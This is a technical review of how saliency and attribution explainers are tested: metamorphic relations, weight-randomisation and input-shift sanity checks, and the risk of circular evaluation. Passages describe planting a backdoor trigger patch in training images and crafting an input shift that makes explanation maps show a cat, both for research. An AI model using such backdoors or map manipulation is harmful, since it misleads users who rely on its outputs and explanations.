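# Testing explanation methods with other explanation methods: metamorphic tests and the problem of circularity

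## Explanation methods, the missing right answer, and metamorphic tests

An explanation method, or explainer, takes a machine-learning model and one of its inputs and returns an account of what the model's output depended on. Most explainers in common use return an attribution, which assigns an importance score to each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column. For pixels, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer might use one to find out why a model fails.

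People want explanations of a model because they cannot follow its arithmetic, and for the same reason they can seldom check whether an explanation is right. Researchers commonly get around this in one of two ways. They change something whose effect on the explanation they believe they can predict and check whether the prediction holds, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, or they compare the explanation with a second one. With either test, researchers can end up assuming what they set out to establish.

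### How the methods compute an attribution

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) illustrate attribution with a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative and the review "a sometimes tedious film". This section uses the same review.

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) used it to make class saliency maps. One backward pass through an image classifier gives the gradient of the class score at every pixel, and pixels with large gradients appear bright on the map. With text, the model first turns each word into a list of numbers, so the explainer takes a gradient for each number and combines them into one score per word, such as "tedious" or "film". Gradient times input multiplies each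 gradient by the feature's value. The idea comes from linear models, where analysts multiply a coefficient by a variable's value to see what that variable contributed.

Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: the output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets no credit, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for absence (a black image, or zeros in place of the word's numbers), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way. For feature i of a model F:

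IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions from Integrated Gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property the method's inventors call completeness.

Leave-one-out is simpler. It deletes "tedious", runs the classifier on "a sometimes film", and uses the change in the output as the word's score. The version for images is called occlusion. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a picture with a grey patch and mapped the resulting changes in the probability of the correct class.

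LIME makes many copies of the input with random words missing, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint payoff in game theory. The calculation starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time in some order, and credits each with the change in output when it is added. A feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders. Four words have only 24 orders, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to run through, so practical versions sample or approximate. The user must also decide what "absent" means, since most models can't process an input with missing features.

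Grad-CAM works on convolutional image networks, whose layers produce stacks of coarse grids called feature maps. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the method in three steps. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, usually in the last convolutional layer. It then averages each map's gradients into a single weight. Finally, it multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, and keeps only the positive part of the sum. This gives a blurry heat map, which software enlarges to the size of the picture.

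Attention weights, unlike all of these, are part of the model's ordinary computation and are not produced to explain it. Many language models process a word by mixing in information from the other words, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mix, which add up to one. Some researchers treat these weights as measures of importance, so if the classifier puts most of its attention on "tedious", they conclude that "tedious" mattered most.

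A function simple enough to check by hand shows how much the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley rule on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, using a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The other rows follow from the definitions above, with removed features set to zero.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
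| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ |

All of these results are calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. A small change to x₂ does nothing, because x₁ is the smaller number, while setting x₂ to zero reduces the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude more generally that every attribution method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, or which altered inputs count as near. These choices matter a good deal on real models. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below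 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the answer key

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize many papers for conflating the two. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and an explanation attributes this to the word "tedious". The explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the classifier used that word. The classifier may instead have learned that very short reviews tend to be negative. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

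The words people mark as justifying a verdict can be a poor answer key for explanation methods, because the model may have relied on different words. Ju and colleagues trained a model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time. An attribution that assigned almost no weight to the question would look wrong to a human marker, but it might well be right for many of these answers.

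Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

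Anyone with a model's file can read every number in it and repeat every step of its calculation. Ju and colleagues note that deep models are opaque because the calculation is too complicated for people to understand, not because it is inaccessible. Nobody has a correct translation of those steps into words or pixels, which is what an explanation method is meant to supply. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar argument against using human judges of faithfulness, who would not need the explanation if they understood the model. Researchers do know what a correct explanation should show when they have planted a feature that the model is bound to use. For an ordinary model, an odd-looking explanation is hard to interpret. When Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, the network may have relied on the leaf, or the method may have been wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues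 report that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to distinguish between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method, and side effects of altering the data.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers encountered this difficulty much earlier. They call any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct an oracle, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources. The problem arises with compilers, large simulations and route-finding programs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed building new test cases from old ones and checking how the outputs relate to each other.

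Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004) give a numerical example in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*. A program for computing sines returns 0.8415 for an angle of 57.3 degrees. The tester cannot tell whether that is right without another source of sines. But sin(x) = sin(180° − x) holds for every angle, so the tester runs the program again on 122.7 degrees and gets 0.8402. The two outputs should be equal but differ, so the tester can conclude that the program has a fault without knowing the sine of either angle.

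The equation is a metamorphic relation, a stated link between the outputs for two or more related inputs, which a tester can check without knowing any correct output. A test case that breaks the link is a violation. The link need not be an equality. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) checked that a search engine returns no more results when the user adds a keyword. Google gave about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so the relation held.

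Passing a metamorphic test proves much less than failing one. A program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy sin(x) = sin(180° − x). Chen, Kuo and colleagues examined a faulty sine program that gave correct answers for all five textbook angles they tried. When they applied ten relations to each angle, sin(x) = sin(x + 360°) held all five times, sin(x) = sin(180° − x) failed twice, and a longer identity involving three angles failed every time. A tester who had picked only the first of these would have passed the program. Using varied relations makes it more likely that a fault will be caught. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) had students write relations for five Java programs with deliberately inserted faults, and found that a small number of diverse relations caught about as many faults as an oracle.

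A violation shows that something is wrong, but the error can be in the relation itself. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested a correct calculator against the rule that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. Addition broke the rule in 1% of cases, those where both inputs were zero. Relations used in machine learning can also hold only for some inputs. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, gave mirror images of handwritten digits the same labels as the originals, but could do so only for 0, 1 and 8.

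### Relations for explainers

An explainer is a program without an oracle, so metamorphic testing applies to it. A tester can vary the input, the model or the explainer. Replacing "film" with "movie" in the input should leave "tedious" as the top-ranked word. Replacing the model's learned numbers with random ones should change the explanation. To vary the explainer, the tester can, for example, run LIME again on a fresh random sample, which should produce the same ranking. Some relations have to require change, because an explainer that always highlighted the first word of the sentence would satisfy any number of relations that require stability.

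In each case the tester must state what the explanation should do. This is harder to justify for an explainer than for a sine program, because the sine identity is a theorem and no theorem guarantees that a classifier treats "film" and "movie" alike. Jacovi and Goldberg found that published tests of faithfulness rest on a few assumptions, which are often unstated. One is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it makes similar decisions on them. Another is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

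Ju and colleagues tested the first of these assumptions. They built a two-stage classifier for film reviews. The first stage selects a fifth of the words in a review, and the second sees only those words, so a researcher can observe directly which words reached the final decision. The team then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the verdict but changed the selection. With 10% of the words altered, 31.8% of the reviews had a rewording whose selection shared no word with the original one, and with 20% altered the figure was 50.5%. A faithful explainer would have to give different explanations for such a pair, and a test that required stability would penalize it. Because an algorithm searched for these rewordings, the results give little indication of how often an everyday paraphrase has the same effect, but they do show that the assumption can fail with no outward sign. Spieker,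 Betten and Gotlieb (2026), who wrote metamorphic relations for SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, accordingly treat a violation as a reason for further analysis and not as proof that the explainer failed.

### Circular evaluation

The reference is whatever an evaluator compares an explanation with. An evaluation is circular when its reference is the tested method itself, another method that nobody has validated, or a standard that depends on an unproved assumption that the tested method also makes.

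The simplest form of circularity is testing a method against itself. If a researcher tests leave-one-out by deleting its top-ranked word and measuring how much the output changes, the result is the leave-one-out score for that word.

In the second form, the reference is a different explainer of unknown quality, as when a researcher judges attention weights by their agreement with gradients. If the two disagree, the researcher can conclude at most that one of them is unfaithful, but not which one, and as in the min(x₁, x₂) example, both may be faithful. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the two methods would fail in different ways.

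A shared assumption is harder to spot because the reference and the method can look very different. Suppose a test requires identical explanations for any two networks whose outputs are always identical. Integrated Gradients will always pass because its inventors adopted that requirement as an axiom, so we can't learn from a pass whether two such networks compute their outputs differently. A similar problem can arise in software testing, where engineers have tried to replace a missing oracle with several independently written versions of a program, taking agreement as a sign of correctness. Liu and colleagues point out that the versions may not be independent, and that a fault they all share makes them agree on a wrong answer.

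## Randomised weights and shifted inputs: two early tests of saliency maps

In 2017 and 2018, two teams with members at Google Brain tested saliency maps without knowing what a correct map would look like. Both ran metamorphic tests, although neither used the term. One team shifted the numbers that encode an image without changing the network's output, and required the map to stay the same. The other randomised the network's learned weights and required the map to change.

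### A shift that the network cancels

Each unit in the first layer of a network multiplies the input values by its weights, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used the bias to cancel a change in the input. If every input shifts by the same vector m, the weighted sum in each unit changes by w·m, and subtracting w·m from the bias cancels that change. This gives a second network with the same weights, whose output for a shifted input equals the first network's output for the original input. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the two networks' explanations should match too, and call this requirement input invariance.

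A single unit with two inputs is enough to produce a violation. With weights w = (2, −1), a bias of 0 and the input x = (1, 3), the output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. Adding (1, 1) changes the input to (2, 4) and the weighted sum to 0, so the bias must change to −1 to keep the output at −1.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Bias | 0 | −1 |
| Output | −1 | −1 |
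| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −3) | (4, −4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline fixed at (0, 0) | (2, −3) | (4, −4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the input | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that classified small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 98.3% accuracy. The first version of the network took pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the second took values from −1 to 0. Gradient maps were identical for the two versions, as were maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Gradient times input failed the test because its maps differed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back layer by layer and divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, also failed.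 SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps for many noisy copies of an image, got the same result as the method it averaged.

Integrated Gradients passed with one baseline and failed with another. Its defenders reply that the method explains the difference between a baseline and the input, so the baseline should shift when the input does. In the failed test, the baseline stayed at zero, which represents black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. The test therefore compared how the digit differs from a black image with how it differs from a white one, and there is no reason for those explanations to match. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the lowest pixel value as the baseline, it moved from 0 to −1, still represented black, and gave identical maps.

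They then looked for shifts that this baseline would not follow. They first added a picture of checkered boxes, which changes some pixels more than others while the baseline remains a uniform image, and the boxes appeared in the map. Next, for one chosen digit, they solved for the shift that would make gradient times input reproduce a drawing of a cat, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed legible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, but not in the map from PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data and so adjusts to any constant shift.

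Shifting the baseline by the same cat image would again restore the original Integrated Gradients map, because the distance from baseline to input and the gradients along the way would both be unchanged. But a user can do that only if they know what someone added to the data, and gradient times input has no baseline to shift. Kindermans and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients leaves the choice of baseline to the user. They add that anyone would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but it is unclear how anyone would catch a similar distortion in an explanation for audio or text.

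This relation is better justified than most relations for explainers, because algebra guarantees that the two networks do the same thing with every input. But a pass is weak evidence, because the gradient and Guided Backpropagation could not have failed. They calculate their maps from weights and activations that are identical in the two networks.

### Wiping out what the network learned

A saliency map can't help anyone debug a trained network if it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For the weight test, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more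 than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. In both tests, the map for an image should differ substantially from the one for the properly trained network.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, resetting its weights in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. They compared maps using rank correlation, once on the raw attributions and once on their absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. For the photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch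 by patch, and a score that compares edge directions. A gradient map compared with random noise scored about 0 on every measure.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the team reset. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several resets, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost at once. The label test gave similar results, with Guided Backpropagation still marking most of a digit as relevant for a network trained on shuffled labels.

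Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often outline the object in a picture, and people expect a classifier to rely on that object, so an edge map can look plausible without reflecting how any model works.

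A very small network shows how a saliency map can turn into an edge map. Suppose the network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In an evenly coloured area, the same positions give positive results around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge. This also happens when the filter weights are random. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a mathematical account of why methods that alter the backward pass, such as Guided Backpropagation, produce maps that line up with the input picture even when a hidden layer has random weights.

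### Measuring the change

Four of the same researchers had already made a stronger claim in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They reported that networks with random weights gave explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those from trained networks. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), attributing the result for their own method to the way similarity was measured. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of zero, whatever the network. The maps from the trained and random networks therefore share zeros at most pixels, which inflates the rank correlation of their absolute values. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation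 above 0.8 if the same half of the entries is set to zero in both.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as they reset the network. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives almost the same figure, 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map. They warn that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

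The two sides disagree less than it seems. The signed values from Integrated Gradients depend on the weights, but a person looking at a heat map of absolute values would have trouble telling a trained network from a random one. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualization needs more work and say they have not shown the explanations to be trustworthy.

A low similarity score can also mislead. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM depends on the covariance between two patches, or how much their pixels vary together. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so noise gets nearly the best possible score. The gradients of deep networks fluctuate from pixel to pixel much like noise. Gradient maps may therefore have done well partly because they are noisy, and we can't tell from the score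 alone how much of the result is due to noise and how much to sensitivity to the weights.

Other measures err in the opposite direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. After a full reset of the weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, where 1 means the maps are proportional. By that measure the method failed badly, but the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they rank the patches differently.

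### How much the map should change

For some tasks, the map perhaps should not change much when the weights are randomised. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a network with random weights may respond mainly to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that both maps could then be right, and that one could learn nothing about the explanation method from their similarity. They suspect the same of ImageNet photographs that show one centred object.

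To test this, they built tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of the picture. They placed a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, beside a picture from another group, such as a baboon, and always took the label from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves when the network had random weights, but only the espresso when the network had been trained on the pairs. The plain gradient did the same. In a simpler task, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For a complete digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from the untrained network's.

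Yona and Greenfeld present example pictures rather than scores over a whole test set, and their network for the pairs reached only about 77% accuracy. Their evidence is still enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on what the network has learned. It does not make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where the maps did stay the same. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failed weight test reflects a particular combination of method and task, for which the network's built-in structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that once the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

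Resetting layers from the output down creates a further problem, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. If a stretch of lake in a photograph doesn't affect the lower layers' output, it can't affect the upper layers, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake dark both before and after the reset. Binder and colleagues also prove that the units most active just below the reset layers will probably still contribute most to the output. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, resetting the layer may hardly matter. When the team reset one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. A completely different map would have misrepresented the network.

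Binder and colleagues had started from a conflict between the weight test and a patch test. In each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they blurred the 30 patches that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than these three on the weight test. The conflict doesn't establish which test is wrong. Blurring patches produces unnatural images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and using the result as a reference would mean judging one unvalidated test by another. Their argument about the lower layers doesn't depend on the patch test. They recommend the weight test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map, and advise against ranking methods by how far their maps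 change.

### Repairs and current use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The smooth version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before the comparison, and resets the layers from the input upwards. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then changed much less than before, while the scores for Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. This supports the suspicion that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

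The efficient version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It resets the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, using the entropy H of its attribution values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range:

score = (H after reset − H before reset) / H before reset

Pure noise is as complex before the reset as after it, so it should score about zero. In the experiments, Guided Backpropagation overtook the gradient methods. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, but not always last, because in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly lower. The efficient version also assumes that a faithful map of a random network is more complex than one of a trained network. If a correct map became simpler after the reset, the method would score lower. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested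 changed to some degree, so all of them passed when the test was used as a yes-or-no check.

Researchers still use both the weight test and the shift test, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the two together. Papers from 2026 vary in how much of the criticism they address. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can resemble edge detection, and tests it on 100 ImageNet pictures by resetting every weight in the model. The maps from before and after the reset had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected barely overlapped. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to a weather model, compares the maps from the trained and random models with each other. It also compares each map with the input, a useful control that helps to show how much of the map is a copy of the data.

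*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections to top-down resets and calls the test a complementary diagnostic tool. But it still resets only the last three layers of its network, and it describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity scores as performing "best". Binder and colleagues had warned against ranking methods by these scores.

*FedXCrop* (2026), on identifying crop diseases from photographs of leaves, reports enough detail to show how much the interpretation matters. On 40 pictures of apple leaves, resetting the final layer reduced the correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was 0.75 after the same reset and 0.81 when the reset included the next block of layers. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after the reset reached earlier blocks. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image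 structure determines much of its map. That may be right, but most of the trained network was still in place when the correlation was high, and a faithful map would have kept some of its structure too. SmoothGrad also averages away the noise that makes other gradient maps look different after a reset. The later drop shows that its maps depend on the weights of the earlier layers.

### Constant maps and noise maps

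Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, tested Fake-CAM, an explainer that ignores its input. It returns the same map for every picture, with a low score in the top left corner and the same high score everywhere else. Fake-CAM scored 0, the best possible result, on a standard measure of how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. It would also pass the shift test and any other test that only requires the map to stay the same.

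The weight test should catch a constant map, because the map doesn't change when the network does, but this depends on the scoring. Correlation is undefined for a completely flat map, so researchers need a rule for such cases. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts the similarity as 0 whenever a map is flat. The rule makes sense for the case that prompted it, in which LIME and a version of SHAP returned flat maps for a random network whose output no longer depended on the parts of the image they were varying. But it would also give the best possible score to an explainer that returned a flat map for every network.

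By contrast, an explainer that draws a new random map each time it runs will pass any test that only requires two maps to differ, but will fail any test that requires two maps to match. Real methods can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. Guided Backpropagation passed the shift test but failed the weight test on ordinary photographs, while gradient times input failed the shift test but passed the weight test if the researchers kept the signs of the map's values. Someone who ran only one of the two tests would have missed one of these failures.

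An explainer can pass both kinds of test and still be worthless. Suppose it seeds a random-number generator with the network's weights, but not its biases, and returns the noise as its map. The two networks in the shift test have the same weights, so their maps are identical. New weights, or weights learned from shuffled labels, give an unrelated map. This explainer passes every test that Kindermans, Adebayo and their colleagues devised, but its maps contain no information about which pixels the network used. Sarpong and Commey describe the weight and label tests as necessary for an attribution method but not sufficient.

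## Seven saliency tools tested on altered photographs

*One Step Further* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), from Xi'an Jiaotong University, was among the first papers to apply metamorphic testing to explainers under that name. It changed what the pictures showed, whereas the shift test changed the numbers that encode a picture and the weight test changed the network. It tested seven saliency tools on 877,324 altered images and found that Grad-CAM gave the most reliable explanations.

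### Boxes, patches and three alterations

Fan and colleagues started with two kinds of picture for which they thought they knew where a good map should be bright.

The first kind came from object detection, where people have drawn a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in a photograph. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map should be bright inside the dog's box. The second kind contained a backdoor trigger. A tester plants a trigger by pasting a small patch, such as a yellow square, onto some of the training pictures and changing their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to assign that class to any picture with the patch, so the map for such a picture should highlight the patch.

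Fan and colleagues then produced new pictures with three operators, none of which alters the main object. One inserts an object, another deletes an object, and the third applies feature squeezing to the background, removing detail by, for example, using fewer colours. The metamorphic relation is that the explanation of the main object should not change. If someone pastes a ball next to a dog, removes a chair, or flattens the colours of the lawn, the map should stay on the dog. Each altered picture keeps the box or patch of its original, so nobody has to draw new ones. That makes it easy to produce hundreds of thousands of test cases, but any error in the original box or patch carries over to every altered copy.

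All three operators require the map to stay the same, so a constant blob in the middle of every picture would never violate the relation, although the boxes would expose it whenever the object was off-centre. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) adds the opposite requirement. Under its metric, maps should be similar when an alteration leaves the predicted class unchanged and have a low structural similarity (SSIM) when the class changes, which would catch the constant blob without any boxes. But noisy maps also have a low SSIM, and the class can change without the network relying on a different part of the picture. A small difference in the same patch of fur might change the prediction from "husky" to "wolf".

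### Measuring the overlap

Fan and colleagues scored the maps with Intersection-over-Minimum (IoMin). For two regions A and B, it divides the number of pixels they share by the size of the smaller region:

IoMin(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The usual measure in object detection is intersection-over-union (IoU), which divides the number of pixels the two regions share by the number in at least one of them. The two measures can give very different scores. The table compares them for a 100 by 100 pixel picture with a 40 by 40 pixel box.

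| Region highlighted by the map | Pixels shared with the box | IoMin | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the box | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| A 20 by 20 square inside the box | 400 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The whole picture | 1,600 | 1 | 0.16 |
| A 40 by 40 square, 10 pixels too far left | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 pixels, of which 200 lie outside the box | 800 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

A saliency map that highlights the whole picture is uninformative but gets a perfect IoMin score, as does one that highlights a single pixel anywhere in the box. IoMin therefore compares tools fairly only if they highlight regions of the same size. A tester has to choose a cut-off to turn a saliency map into a region, and the same cut-off can give a small region for one tool and a large one for another. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in its own tests by keeping the top 10%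 of features for every tool.

Once the size is fixed, IoMin has an advantage over IoU. In the example, a map of 1,000 pixels can't fill a box of 1,600, so its IoU can't exceed 0.625 even if every pixel is inside the box, while its IoMin can reach 1. IoMin gives the share of the map that lies inside the box when the box is larger than the map, and the share of the box that the map covers when the box is smaller. In the second case, highlighted pixels outside the box don't lower the score.

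The score a tool can get by luck also varies from picture to picture. The expected IoMin of a map of randomly chosen pixels is the share of the picture covered by the map or the box, whichever is larger. For a map covering a tenth of the picture, that is 0.16 with the 40 by 40 box but 0.64 with an 80 by 80 box. A score of 0.6 would therefore be good evidence with the smaller box but not with the larger one, where random pixels would score higher on average.

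IoMin does not depend on the shape of a map, so 400 scattered pixels inside the box score as well as a solid square. But compact maps may still have an advantage. Grad-CAM computes its map on a coarse grid. If the grid is 7 by 7, each cell covers about 2% of the picture, and the top tenth of the map is only about five cells, usually close together. The top tenth of a gradient map is more likely to consist of specks, some of them far from the object. The gradient map's lower score is fair if the network did not use the pixels under those specks. Otherwise, Grad-CAM scores higher because it leaves out pixels the network used. A coarse map may also change less when someone edits the background, since a small edit moves the highlighted region only if it changes the ranking of whole cells.

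Grad-CAM also passed the weight test, which is separate evidence in its favour, but comparison with the boxes should show whether its maps highlight the right pixels.

### Whether the network uses the object in the box

People draw bounding boxes to show where an object is, but a network may use other parts of the picture to identify it. An explainer could ignore the classifier, run a separate object detector, and shade the main object it finds. Its maps would match nearly all the boxes and would hardly change if someone pasted in a ball or flattened the colours of the lawn, so it might well rank first on the photographs with boxes.

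Ju and colleagues see some value in comparing explanations with human annotations. Many attribution methods don't use those annotations, so if a method's scores resemble them, the resemblance may come from the model's reasoning. For pictures, though, it can also come from the picture itself, which is all an edge detector uses.

Disagreement with the annotations is even weaker evidence, because they record what people expect the model to use, which may not be what it uses. When the questions were left blank, the reading-comprehension model that Ju and colleagues trained kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. For most of the answers it kept, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the question, just as a correct label on a photograph of a dog doesn't prove that the network used the part of the image showing the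 dog.

In *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how often image models get the right answer for the wrong reason. They applied metamorphic relations to the models themselves. If a model relies on the object, its output should stay similar when the background changes but not when the object is removed. They used 25 operations to change the background, such as moving the object to a new scene or turning the old scene grey, and 13 to remove the object, such as painting over it. They combined the results into an object-relevancy score between 0 and 1 for each prediction.

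They then counted the correct predictions that looked sound but had a low relevancy score. For the ten ImageNet classifiers, these were predictions with the true label among the top five guesses, a probability of at least 0.5, and a relevancy score of at most 0.5. They made up between 5.3% and 6.7% of each classifier's correct predictions. For ten object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, the share ranged from 8.5% to 29.1%. All ten classifiers had low scores on the same 771 images, which suggests that the low scores were partly due to the photographs.

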